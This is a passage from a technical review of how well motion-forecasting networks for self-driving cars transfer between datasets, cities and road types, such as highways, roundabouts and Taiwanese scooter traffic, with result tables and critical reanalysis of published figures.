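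Much of Waymo's apparent success on nuScenes came from the size of its dataset. With the full datasets, AutoBot trained on Waymo was 11% worse on nuScenes than AutoBot trained on nuScenes itself, and with equal numbers of samples it was 31% worse.

### From one city to another

Datasets differ in sensors, labelling and map-making as well as traffic, so Feng and colleagues also ran a test within a single dataset, nuPlan, which covers several cities. They took 10,000 samples from each of three cities, trained AutoBot on one city at a time and measured brier-minFDE₆ in all three.

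| AutoBot trained on | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every predictor did best in its own city, so differences in recording equipment can't be the whole reason for transfer losses. The predictor trained on Singapore had the highest average error, which Feng and colleagues expected because traffic in Singapore keeps left. Shifting and rotating the scene can't correct for this, because turning left-hand traffic into right-hand traffic requires mirroring the scene.

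Which side of the road people drive on explains only some of these results. The predictor trained on Boston had a larger gap to the local predictor in Pittsburgh (71%), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (62%). The predictor trained on Pittsburgh had a gap of only 23% in Boston. Perhaps the Pittsburgh samples contain a wider range of situations than the Boston ones, as Waymo's do compared with nuScenes's, but that is a guess.

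Whole driving systems can also perform worse in a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test of SparseDrive, a network that uses sensor data to plan the car's own path. When SparseDrive was trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the recorded one in Boston, but between 1.06 and 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

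These figures measure the drop from home performance, so they include any difference in difficulty between the districts. Results within Singapore suggest that such differences are large. The path error was nearly the same in One-North and Queenstown, but the collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which adapts driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, cautions against comparing its realism scores between cities.

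Different datasets can also cover the same cities. nuPlan and nuScenes both include Boston and Singapore, so a nuScenes test meant to be unfamiliar could include streets from the nuPlan training data. To avoid this, *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* uses only nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes for training.

### Training on all three datasets

Pooling the datasets helped most where local data was scarce. MTR's error fell by 21% on nuScenes and 4% on Argoverse 2, and did not change on Waymo, which supplied almost 90% of the pooled trajectories. MTR trained on the pooled data ranked first on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time, with a minADE₅ of 0.96 metres, although the other entries may not have used extra data.

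AutoBot gained less: its error fell by 9% on nuScenes but rose slightly on Argoverse 2, from 2.51 to 2.54. Feng and colleagues suggest that its 1.5 million parameters are too few to absorb the additional scenes. However, its average error over the three datasets fell steadily as they increased the amount of pooled data from 20% to 100%, so more data still helped even this small network.

*DeepUrban* (2026) offers newer evidence for pooling training data. It reports that adding traffic scenes recorded from the air to the nuScenes training set reduced ADE by up to 44.1% and FDE by up to 44.3% on nuScenes, for forecasts 4 seconds ahead. These figures come from the most favourable comparisons, so a typical gain would be smaller.

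Feng and colleagues also broke down MTR's nuScenes results by the shape of the true path. A "straight right" path goes mostly straight but drifts right.

| Path | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Straight right | 4.85 | 3.13 |
| Straight left | 4.26 | 3.06 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
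| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 |
| All paths | 2.86 | 2.27 |

Pooling reduced the error on turns and drifting paths far more than on straight driving, which nuScenes already covers well. The overall improvement of 0.59 obscures this difference because straight paths dominate the average. The paper's text reports an improvement for every type of path, but its table shows that the error for stationary vehicles rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23. These errors are surprisingly large for vehicles that hardly move. Brier-minFDE includes a probability penalty of at most 1, so even the best of six forecasts must have ended more than a metre from the true position on average.

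The largest improvement, from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns, should be treated with caution. U-turns are very rare in all three datasets, so a few cases can change the score a lot. MTR also had an error of 5.96 on right U-turns when Feng and colleagues trained and tested it on Waymo alone. The pooled predictor learned mainly from Waymo, so it seems unlikely that it learned to forecast these turns well in Boston and Singapore.

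The breakdown of the nuScenes cases by Kalman-filter error is more sobering.

| Kalman filter's error | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 2.73 | 2.23 |
| 30 to 50 m | 4.52 | 2.97 |
| 50 to 100 m | 4.25 | 4.20 |

Pooling cut the error by a third in the middle band, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the many cases of medium difficulty it added. In the hardest band, the error barely changed, even with 2 million training trajectories. This band contains drastic changes of motion, in which a planner has little room for error. For example, a car that brakes evenly from 60 km/h to a standstill over the 6 seconds stops 50 metres short of its constant-velocity forecast.

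### Other results from UniTraj

The order of training matters too. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo samples and then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on Argoverse 2. Its error fell by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but rose by 0.52 on Waymo. In the reverse order, its error fell by 2.06 on Waymo and rose by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training on the new data changes parameters that the network used for the old scenes. A developer who adapts a predictor to one city therefore has to test it again in the others.

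Training on computer-generated traffic worked much worse than training on recorded traffic. AutoBot trained on 30,000 artificial scenes had a brier-minFDE₆ of 14.35 on nuScenes, about four times the error of a version trained on nuScenes. Training on the artificial scenes first and then on nuScenes gave 3.56, no better than the 3.55 from nuScenes alone. The artificial scenes followed simple rules, and more realistic ones might give better results.

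AutoBot's forecasts lost less accuracy between datasets for pedestrians than for vehicles. On Waymo, the version trained on Argoverse 2 had a minFDE₆ of 1.75 metres for pedestrians, 37% higher than the version trained on Waymo. For vehicles, the gap was 118%. In the other direction, from Waymo to Argoverse 2, the gaps were 9% for pedestrians and 42% for vehicles. The pedestrian results cover only people near roads in two city-driving datasets, a much narrower range than pedestrian traffic in general.

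### Argoverse 2 to Waymo and back

Feng and colleagues found that predictors trained on Waymo transferred better than those trained on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues also moved predictors between these two datasets and found the opposite. They had expected the larger Waymo set to produce more robust predictors, but most predictors lost more accuracy when moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction.

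They wanted to know whether the way a network represents paths affects transfer. Most predictors take and produce a path as a sequence of points. This lets them express almost any path, including one with the jitter of a noisy measurement. Yao and colleagues used polynomials instead, with the formula

p(τ) = Σ C(N, n) τⁿ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ⁿ wₙ, for n = 0, …, N

Here τ runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at its end, C(N, n) is the binomial coefficient, and the N + 1 control points wₙ determine the shape of the curve. With N = 5, six control points describe 5 seconds of history in 12 numbers, compared with 100 for the 50 recorded positions. Lanes and crosswalks become curves with N = 3, which also removes differences in how densely each dataset places its map points.

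*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao's dissertation on the same work, explains how the network produces a 6-second forecast:

1. It predicts the agent's position, velocity and acceleration 3 seconds ahead and again 6 seconds ahead.
2. It adds the agent's tracked position at the present moment, which makes seven quantities.
3. A curve with N = 6 has seven control points, so the seven quantities determine exactly one curve. That curve is the forecast.

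The forecast is smooth and starts at the agent's current position. This restriction reduces accuracy only slightly, because real vehicles also move smoothly. For 8-second vehicle paths in Waymo, the best-fitting curve with N = 6 was off by an average of 3.7 centimetres along the path and 1.6 centimetres to the side.

Yao and colleagues built two main versions of the network, each with about 345,000 parameters. EP-Q (EP stands for "everything polynomial") is trained, like QCNet, to make six forecasts for every agent in the scene. EP-F follows Forecast-MAE, which makes six forecasts for one selected agent and one for each of the others. They compared these versions with QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million).

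To align the tasks, they gave every predictor 5 seconds of history. Waymo's recordings last 9.1 seconds, so this left 4.1 seconds to forecast. They also removed lane boundaries and junction labels, and scored one agent in each scene. The training sets contained 199,908 scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo. The table gives minADE₁ in metres from the dissertation, which includes a later run of QCNet.

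| Predictor | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.823 | 1.659 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.889 | 1.614 |
| EP-Q | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.821 | 1.464 |
| EP-F | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.826 | 1.524 |

Of the four predictors trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q was the worst on that dataset but the best on Waymo when judged on a single forecast. Forecast-MAE was close to QCNet on Argoverse 2 but far behind it on Waymo. Argoverse 2 scores were therefore a poor guide to choosing a predictor for Waymo, at least for a single forecast. When judged on the best of six forecasts, QCNet kept a narrow lead over EP-Q on Waymo, with a minADE₆ of 0.516 metres against 0.530.

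Yao and colleagues measured robustness by the drop from home. The Argoverse-trained EP-Q had 2% lower error on Waymo than at home, while the Waymo-trained EP-Q had 78% higher error on Argoverse 2 than at home, so they judged that training on Waymo generalised worse. Neither the paper nor the dissertation calculates the gap to a local predictor, but it can be calculated from the errors in the table. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained EP-Q had an error of 1.464 metres against 1.161 for the local version, a gap of 26%. On Waymo, the Argoverse-trained EP-Q had an error of 1.139 metres against 0.821, a gap of 39%. By this measure, training on Waymo transferred better.

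| Predictor | Drop from home, trained on Argoverse 2 | Drop from home, trained on Waymo | Gap to local, trained on Argoverse 2 | Gap to local, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | +46% | +102% | +60% | +84% |
| Forecast-MAE | +76% | +82% | +96% | +63% |
| EP-Q | −2% | +78% | +39% | +26% |
| EP-F | +22% | +85% | +59% | +41% |

The order reverses for every predictor except QCNet. With minFDE₆ it reverses only for EP-Q and EP-F, because Forecast-MAE transfers better from Waymo by both measures. Most of these results therefore agree with those of Feng and colleagues when transfer is measured by the gap to a local predictor. Despite its drop of −2%, EP-Q did lose accuracy by moving to Waymo, since the test there was easier and a version trained on Waymo did much better on the same scenes.

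The comparison is somewhat uneven. According to the dissertation, the predictors trained on Argoverse 2 learned to forecast 6 seconds ahead and those trained on Waymo learned to forecast 4.1 seconds ahead, although the tests scored both over 4.1 seconds. The Waymo training set was also more than twice as large as the Argoverse 2 set.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the large drops after training on Waymo. One is that their preparation of the data made Waymo easier. Waymo's creators favoured agents that depart from constant velocity after the first 1.1 seconds. Yao and colleagues start the forecast at 5 seconds, so many of those manoeuvres become part of the history given to the predictor. They found that agents do stay closer to constant velocity after this later start. An easier Waymo would by itself increase the drop in performance from Waymo to other datasets, even if predictors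 trained on Waymo had learned just as much. Yao and colleagues also make the stronger claim that training on easier cases leaves a predictor unprepared for harder ones, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Their other explanation is measurement noise, which the dissertation estimates to be two to three times as large for vehicles in Argoverse 2 as in Waymo. Smooth curves help a network ignore noise in its training data, so they could help more when it is trained on noisy data and tested on clean data than the other way round. The dissertation also suggests that the training settings may not suit Waymo, because earlier work had tuned them for Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues leave the question open.

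Waymo's maps contain more lanes and points than Argoverse 2's, and training QCNet on them exhausted the 192 gigabytes of available memory. In the paper, Yao and colleagues therefore limited QCNet to the 50 agents and 80 map elements nearest the self-driving car, and they suggest that this may explain its poor transfer from Waymo. For the dissertation, Yao repeated the run with 150 map elements, the same limit as for the polynomial networks. QCNet's minADE₆ still rose by 95% on Argoverse 2, compared with 102% before, so the tighter limit explains at most a small part of the poor transfer.

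It is also unclear how much of EP-Q's success comes from polynomials. EP-Q has less than a twentieth of QCNet's parameters, and AutoBot also transferred relatively well for its size in UniTraj without using polynomials. Training on every agent clearly helped QCNet transfer from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. When Yao and colleagues trained it on only the selected agent in each Argoverse 2 scene, its minFDE₁ rose by 72% on Waymo, compared with 46% when they trained it on all agents. Training on every agent did not help QCNet transfer in the other direction.

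### Country roads and high speeds

City datasets contain little fast driving. The L4 Motion Forecasting dataset in *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) has 90,000 scenes recorded by test vehicles in Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, California, mostly in Stuttgart. It includes country roads and German motorways, and its fastest vehicles travel at about 150 km/h, compared with roughly 70 km/h in Argoverse 2. At 150 km/h a vehicle covers 250 metres in 6 seconds, so misjudging its average speed by 2% puts the forecast 5 metres out.

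They gave the dataset the same structure as Argoverse 2 and trained QCNet on each. The table shows brier-minFDE₆, averaged over all the moving agents that the benchmark would score in a multi-agent test. This average is easier to do well on than the one on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, so the two are not comparable.

| QCNet trained on | Tested on L4 | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
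| Argoverse 2 | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| Argoverse 2, then L4 | 1.31 | 1.43 |

QCNet lost more by both measures when moving from Argoverse 2 to L4 than in the other direction. Its drop from home was 63% and its gap to the local version was 54%, compared with 19% and 26% when moving from L4 to Argoverse 2. Demmler and colleagues attribute the better transfer from L4, the smaller dataset, to its wider range of speeds and its complex situations, such as roundabouts. In one roundabout from the test set, the version trained on L4 predicted the paths accurately, while several forecasts from the version trained on Argoverse 2 did not reliably stay on the road.

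This is consistent with the equal-size test in UniTraj, where variety mattered independently of volume. But Demmler and colleagues don't break down their scores by speed or road type, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from fast driving. Some of the loss may also come from differences in how the maps cut lanes into segments.

Continuing to train the Argoverse 2 version on L4 made it almost as accurate as the version trained only on L4. Its error on Argoverse 2 rose from 1.22 to 1.43, but stayed lower than that of a version never trained on Argoverse 2.

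Demmler and colleagues then trained QCNet on each location separately. The version trained on Sunnyvale had a brier-minFDE₆ of 2.42 in Stuttgart, 81% above the local version. The version trained on Stuttgart scored 1.30 in Sunnyvale, slightly better than the 1.35 of the version trained there. The Sunnyvale version is weak because its training set is smaller and contains more highway driving, so this negative gap doesn't mean that German traffic is better training data for California than Californian traffic. Training on both places gave the best result in each, 1.32 in Stuttgart and 1.17 in Sunnyvale.

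They also gave QCNet more information, including speed limits, stop lines and vehicle dimensions, but none of it changed the error on L4 by more than 0.01. They tested these additions only in-domain, so the extra information might still help on unfamiliar roads, where a predictor can't rely on having learned the usual speeds.

### A test in South Korea

In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) took the QCNet model its developers had trained on Argoverse 2 and tested it on vehicles in Daejeon and Sejong, South Korea. Its 4-second forecasts had a minADE of 0.767 metres and a minFDE of 1.460 metres. Oddly, when they trained the same network from scratch on the Korean data, it had a lower minADE of 0.540 metres but a much higher minFDE of 2.720 metres.

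The imported predictor's error was 42% higher than the local one's by minADE but 46% lower by minFDE, so which predictor was worse depends on the metric. The local predictor's scores are also hard to believe. Its final error was five times its average error, which would require the error to grow with roughly the fourth power of time, whereas even a missed braking manoeuvre produces an error that grows with time squared. A fault in the training or scoring seems a more likely cause than a feature of Korean traffic.

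QCNet was also at a disadvantage because it had trained with 5 seconds of history and the Korean recordings provide only 2. Fine-tuning gives a more useful comparison. When Park and colleagues kept QCNet's scene encoder and retrained only its decoder on Korean data, minADE fell from 0.767 to 0.182 metres and minFDE from 1.460 to 0.444 metres. So the encoder trained on American streets was still useful in Korea, even though QCNet's original forecasts were not accurate there.

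## Tests across highways, intersections, roundabouts and mixed traffic

City datasets have a lot in common, even across continents. Westny and colleagues tested transfer across a much wider range of traffic, including German motorways and roundabouts, Chinese intersections and crowds of pedestrians. They trained QCNet separately on each of 24 datasets and tested each trained model on the other 23, for a total of 552 transfers.

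To make so many runs practical, they cut the network from 7.66 million parameters to 1.35 million. In early trials, the smaller network was only slightly less accurate and showed the same trends. They scored every transfer by minADE₆ over 3 seconds, because some of the datasets don't allow a longer test. The short horizon and scoring only the best of six guesses both keep the errors low. The results are therefore better evidence about which transfers are hardest than about how large the errors would be for a planner that needs forecasts 6 or 8 seconds ahead.

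### Between cities and highways

Predictors trained on city traffic did noticeably worse on highways than predictors trained on highway traffic did in cities. Speed probably explains much of this, because the same percentage error in a car's speed puts the forecast several times further off on a highway than in a city. City training data also contains few vehicles at highway speed, so a city-trained network has to extrapolate. Highway data lacks many of the turns cars make in cities, but a slow car can't get very far from a reasonable forecast in 3 seconds.

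Highways are among the easiest scenes for a predictor trained on them, because most vehicles keep to their lane and speed. Errors were low when Westny and colleagues trained QCNet on one of three German motorway datasets (highD, exiD and A43) and tested it on another. The gap between city-trained and highway-trained predictors is therefore especially large on highways.

Urban scenes were harder, even for predictors trained on other urban data. Errors were markedly higher on the roundabout datasets rounD and openDD than on the highway sets. Waymo was one of the most difficult datasets for predictors trained on other data, and only those trained on Lyft Level 5 or the first Argoverse dataset, both recorded in American cities, came reasonably close. Predictors trained on Waymo did well on many of the other datasets.

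### Measuring the distance between two datasets

Running 552 tests is expensive, so Westny and colleagues looked for a way to estimate in advance how well a predictor would transfer. Their method turns each dataset into a probability distribution and measures how poorly one distribution covers another:

1. Train one network on all 24 datasets together. For each agent, an encoder compresses the agent's past motion, its neighbours' motion and any nearby map into 32 numbers. One decoder has to reconstruct the past from these numbers and another has to predict the future, so the 32 numbers must keep whatever matters for both. After training, discard the decoders.
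2. Scale each agent's list of numbers to length 1, so that lists from different datasets are comparable.
3. Average the lists of all agents in a scene, and record how much the agents differ from one another.
4. Average the scenes to get the dataset's mean, μ. Its covariance, Σ, is the spread between the scene averages plus the typical spread within a scene.
5. Treat the dataset as a Gaussian (a bell curve in 32 dimensions) with this mean and covariance. To keep the next step stable, retain only the 16 directions in which the data varies most and add a small constant spread in every direction.
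6. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the test dataset A to the training dataset B.

For two Gaussians with L dimensions, here 32, the divergence is

D(A‖B) = ½ [ tr(Σ_B⁻¹ Σ_A) + (μ_B − μ_A)ᵀ Σ_B⁻¹ (μ_B − μ_A) − L + ln(det Σ_B / det Σ_A) ]

The first two terms divide the spread of A, and the difference between the means, by the spread of B, so they become very large when A contains traffic well outside the range of B. For example, suppose two one-dimensional datasets have the same mean, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of 1 and the wide one has 10. The divergence is 1.8 when the wide dataset is used for training and the narrow one for testing, and 47 when they are swapped. This matches the intuition that a predictor trained on varied traffic can handle a narrow test better than one trained on narrow traffic can handle a varied test.

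The real figures are just as lopsided. The divergence is 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse. MTR's results had the same asymmetry in the earlier tests between these two datasets.

The distances also suggest that "highway" is too broad a category. The three German motorway datasets overlap, while a second group contains three datasets of congested traffic, I-80 and US-101 from the United States and AD4CHE from China. To test the method on new data, Westny and colleagues retrained the encoder without Waymo, exiD and uniD, a dataset from a German campus. The retrained encoder still placed each of them near a similar dataset, such as exiD near highD. With this encoder, the divergence for testing on highD is 58 after training on A43, about 2,000 after Waymo and about 6,500 after US-101. By this measure, Waymo's city driving is better training data for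 a German motorway than congested traffic on a Los Angeles freeway.

### How well the distance predicts transfer

Across the 552 transfers, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.811 with minADE₆, where 1 would mean that transfers with larger divergence always had larger error. The ratio of the two datasets' mean speeds alone gave 0.624, which is high for such a crude measure and supports speed as a major cause of transfer losses. Three other ways of comparing the same lists of numbers gave between 0.41 and 0.48. These are symmetric, so they assign the same distance to both directions of a transfer.

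The correlation of 0.811 may be somewhat optimistic. Westny and colleagues chose the number of dimensions and the treatment of the covariance partly by how well the result correlated with these same transfers. With 128 dimensions instead of 32, the correlation was 0.736. The 552 transfers also aren't independent, since every dataset appears in 46 of them. The errors are in metres, so slow traffic produces small errors almost regardless of the training data, and a measure can correlate with them partly by separating slow test sets from fast ones.

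Their test of how to choose a training source avoids this last problem because it compares sources on one test set at a time. For each of the 24 datasets, they used a rule to pick one of the other 23 for training, then checked how the resulting predictor ranked among the 23 predictors trained on those datasets.

| Rule for choosing the source | Mean rank | In the top three | Mean extra error over the best source |
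|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest KL divergence | 3.0 | 83.3% | 0.10 m (21%) |
| Closest mean speed | 6.3 | 37.5% | 0.34 m (70%) |
| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 20.8% | 0.98 m (243%) |
| Random | 11.9 | 13.2% | 2.59 m (667%) |

The divergence identified one of the three best sources for 20 of the 24 datasets. A few of those 20 were easy, because five of the datasets are the ETH/UCY pedestrian scenes, which closely resemble one another. Without those five, the divergence still succeeded for at least 15 of the other 19.

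Choosing the largest dataset did far worse. That rule means training on Waymo every time, except when Waymo is the test set. Waymo is a good source for many kinds of traffic, but the large average loss shows that it suits some others badly. Pooling several datasets might avoid the problem, but the experiment tested only one source at a time.

### What fine-tuning erases

The divergence also gives some indication of how well a predictor will perform after fine-tuning. When Westny and colleagues fine-tuned predictors from different sources on the first Argoverse dataset, those from sources closer to Argoverse generally had lower errors.

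They then tested how much of the original skill each predictor lost. They used five datasets: AD4CHE, nuScenes, rounD, Waymo and View-of-Delft, a Dutch city dataset with many pedestrians. This gave 20 combinations of a source and a target. For each one, they measured

ΔM = error on the source after fine-tuning − error on the source before

The predictors generally lost more performance when the two datasets differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.729. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.91, so the correlation is fairly clearly positive but its strength is uncertain. A city predictor may therefore lose more of its original performance when moved to highways or roundabouts than when moved to another city.

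### From city streets to roundabouts

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, tested how four predictors handle a change of road type by training each one on Argoverse 2, which according to Demmler and colleagues contains only a few roundabouts, and testing it on rounD. In every test case, one vehicle was waiting to enter a roundabout while another approached inside it. For comparison, they trained each predictor on rounD alone, and fine-tuned the Argoverse 2 version on rounD with a twentieth of the training passes. The table shows minFDE₆ in metres on rounD. The last column compares the Argoverse 2 version with the one trained on rounD alone.

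| Predictor | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Fine-tuned on rounD | Trained on rounD only | Gap to local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 6.34 | 3.59 | 3.62 | +75% |
| Wayformer | 8.07 | 2.68 | 2.98 | +171% |
| AutoBot | 12.46 | 3.18 | 3.99 | +212% |
| FJMP | 15.07 | 6.99 | 5.78 | +161% |

On Argoverse 2, FJMP was almost as accurate as Wayformer (1.65 metres against 1.37), but at the roundabouts its error was nearly twice as high. AutoBot had transferred well between city datasets but had the largest gap here, so small networks do not always transfer well. Its scores also varied widely between training runs, so any single comparison involving it is less certain.

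Brief fine-tuning recovered nearly all the lost performance for three of the four predictors, and made AutoBot and Wayformer better than the versions trained only on rounD, but the errors stayed well above those on Argoverse 2. This fits the finding that roundabouts are hard for local predictors too, although Schumann and colleagues had selected cases in which two vehicles interact.

They also checked whether the forecasts had the right driver going first. They took pairs of cases, one in which the waiting driver entered and one in which the driver held back, and measured how often the predictor gave the driver who entered the higher chance of entering. Guessing would score 0.5. The Argoverse 2 versions scored between 0.97 and 0.98, almost the same as the versions trained on rounD. So the predictors usually ranked the drivers correctly, even though their forecast positions were many metres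 off. Some of these cases may be easy, for example if the car is already braking. The probabilities themselves were poor for every predictor, including those trained on rounD. For the Argoverse 2 versions, the predicted chance of entering was off by 42 to 50 percentage points on average.

If the predictors correctly predicted who would yield, the curved path and the choice of exit are likely causes of the large position errors. In *ROSA*, Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the exit affects forecasts at one roundabout from openDD. They trained a network to make one forecast for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, and then gave it the exit each vehicle would take.

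| Information given to the network | FDE at 1 s | FDE at 3 s | FDE at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and type | 0.70 m | 4.55 m | 10.51 m |
| Also speed, acceleration and heading | 0.14 m | 1.01 m | 2.99 m |
| Also the exit | 0.14 m | 0.96 m | 2.36 m |

Knowing the exit reduced the error by only 5% at 3 seconds but by 21% at 5 seconds. A 3-second test like that of Westny and colleagues misses much of the difficulty of a roundabout, because many cars haven't yet committed to an exit. The 21% is the most this information could offer here, since the exits came from the recordings. A real system would need the other drivers' navigation data. Zhou, Yuan and Han (2026) found in *CARLA-Round* that traffic density had the strongest effect on prediction difficulty in simulated roundabouts.

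### Intersections and roundabouts in one dataset

Moving from Argoverse 2 to rounD changes the country and the camera as well as the road layout. An older test, in Lu, Zhan and colleagues' *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024), keeps more of these constant by using INTERACTION, whose drone recordings include both intersections and roundabouts. They trained their predictor, GNeVA, on one road type at a time and measured minFDE₆ in metres over 3 seconds.

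| GNeVA trained on | Tested at intersections | Tested at roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Roundabouts | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| The whole dataset | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Lu and colleagues report that the version trained on intersections did only about 10% worse at roundabouts than at intersections, which they take as a sign that it generalises well. But the version trained on roundabouts had an error of 1.08 metres on the same roundabout test, and the intersection version's error was 44% higher. The roundabout version even did slightly better at intersections than the version trained on them.

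One possible explanation is that roundabout traffic contains a wider range of curves and plenty of merging and yielding, so intersections contain less that is new to the predictor. The amount of data may also differ between the two versions. Training on the whole dataset cut the error at intersections by almost half, far more than any difference between the two road types. It also produced nearly equal errors at intersections and roundabouts, so roundabouts need not be much harder in 3-second forecasts if the training data covers them well.

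Coverage has to include different kinds of roundabout. GNeVA was trained mostly on large ones, and at an unfamiliar small one it predicted only the path to the nearest exit.

### Scooter traffic in Taiwan

*HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) records traffic in which many drivers don't follow marked lanes, whereas most drivers do in all the vehicle datasets discussed so far. It contains 17.5 hours of drone footage from six busy places in Taiwan, five of them intersections. Scooters outnumber cars, and about 70% of the 65,400 tracks belong to pedestrians, cyclists and riders. Riders pass between lanes of cars and weave through queues. Some turn left in two stages, crossing the junction and then waiting at the far side to cross again. A predictor that has learned to follow the left-turn lane on the map would not forecast this.

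Chen and colleagues used the UniTraj software to train MTR on four datasets and test each version on all four. SinD was recorded by drone at intersections with traffic lights in China, and also has many scooters and bicycles. The table gives brier-minFDE₆.

| MTR trained on | Tested on HetroD | Tested on SinD | Tested on Waymo | Tested on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HetroD | 0.44 | 3.71 | 26.49 | 21.39 |
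| SinD | 3.30 | 2.06 | 26.34 | 16.07 |
| Waymo | 6.71 | 4.26 | 2.28 | 4.01 |
| nuScenes | 6.76 | 5.14 | 10.43 | 2.95 |

On HetroD, the Waymo version had an error of 6.71 and the local version had an error of 0.44, about a fifteenth as large. But the local version's test was unusually easy because Chen and colleagues divided the samples at random, so they trained and tested it at the same six places, and probably on scenes from the same flights. They repeated the test with two stricter divisions.

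| Training and test scenes | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same places, random division | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Different places | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Different hours | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Testing at places absent from the training data raised MTR's error from 0.44 to 1.17, even though the country, the drones and the mix of traffic stayed the same. The Waymo version's error is nearly six times this fairer baseline. Chen and colleagues blame MTR's reliance on a fixed set of typical endpoints taken from its training data. That can't be the only reason, because Wayformer's error also doubled.

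The change of hour had almost no effect, but Chen and colleagues trained on the morning rush and tested on the quieter period before noon. The quieter traffic was probably easier to predict, which may have hidden some of the loss of accuracy. Training on quiet traffic and testing on the rush hour would be harder and more useful for safety.

### Errors by road user and collision risk

Chen and colleagues also broke down MTR's errors on HetroD by risk. They measured risk by time to collision, which is how long the agent would take to hit a road user of another type if both kept moving as they were.

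| Cases | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SinD | Trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other large vehicles | 3.64 | 2.55 | 0.83 |
| Scooters and motorcycles | 8.69 | 4.63 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Under 2 s to collision | 8.51 | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| 2 to 4 s to collision | 8.48 | 4.67 | 1.19 |
| Over 4 s to collision | 7.87 | 4.00 | 0.90 |
| Sparser, less mixed scenes | 5.01 | 3.08 | 0.90 |
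| Denser, more mixed scenes | 8.04 | 4.25 | 1.06 |

These figures come from a filtered set of cases. The HetroD version's average error on this set is about twice its 0.44 in the main test. The three groupings also don't seem to cover the same cases, since their averages differ, so comparisons are safest within each grouping.

Scooters and motorcycles had the largest errors with every version. Pedestrians had the smallest, mainly because they don't travel far. The Waymo version's error was 4.4 times the HetroD version's for cars, 7.5 times for scooters and motorcycles, and 11 times for pedestrians. The error therefore increased least for cars, whose behaviour is most like that in the Waymo data. A single average in metres would not show how much worse the forecasts for pedestrians became.

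The Waymo version's error was only 8% higher in the cases with the greatest collision risk than in those with the least, because it did badly in both. The HetroD version's error was 39% higher. The Waymo version often forecast that agents in dense traffic would go further than they did. Local training removed most of the error, but more of the remaining error was in cases where a mistake could lead to a collision.

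### When local training is not the best

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Wayformer scored better on nuScenes after training on only 30% of Waymo's training data (2.67, where lower is better) than after training on nuScenes itself (2.99). This is an exception to their conclusion that training and testing on the same dataset gives the best results. The difference is small and may partly come from chance variation between training runs. A real advantage is still plausible, because nuScenes provides few vehicle trajectories and much of its traffic drives straight on.

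The same Waymo-trained Wayformer had an error of 10.75 on HetroD, much worse than MTR's 6.71. After the same training, Wayformer beat MTR on nuScenes, Waymo and SinD, so a developer who used any of those three tests to choose between them would have picked the worse predictor for the Taiwanese traffic in HetroD.

### Does the camera's viewpoint matter?

The largest errors in the HetroD tests occurred when predictors trained on drone recordings were tested on recordings made from a car. On Waymo, the best of six forecasts from the predictor trained on HetroD ended more than 25 metres from the true position on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to viewpoint, because tracks recorded from a car are often incomplete. A network trained only on complete tracks may handle incomplete ones badly. A large gap in accuracy remained when the team gave MTR typical endpoints from the test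 dataset.

The datasets differ in more than viewpoint. Drones recorded both SinD and HetroD, but both also show busy Asian intersections with many scooters, which could explain why predictors transfer fairly well between them. Waymo has a different mix of agents and more varied roads, and differences in speed could add many metres to the error.

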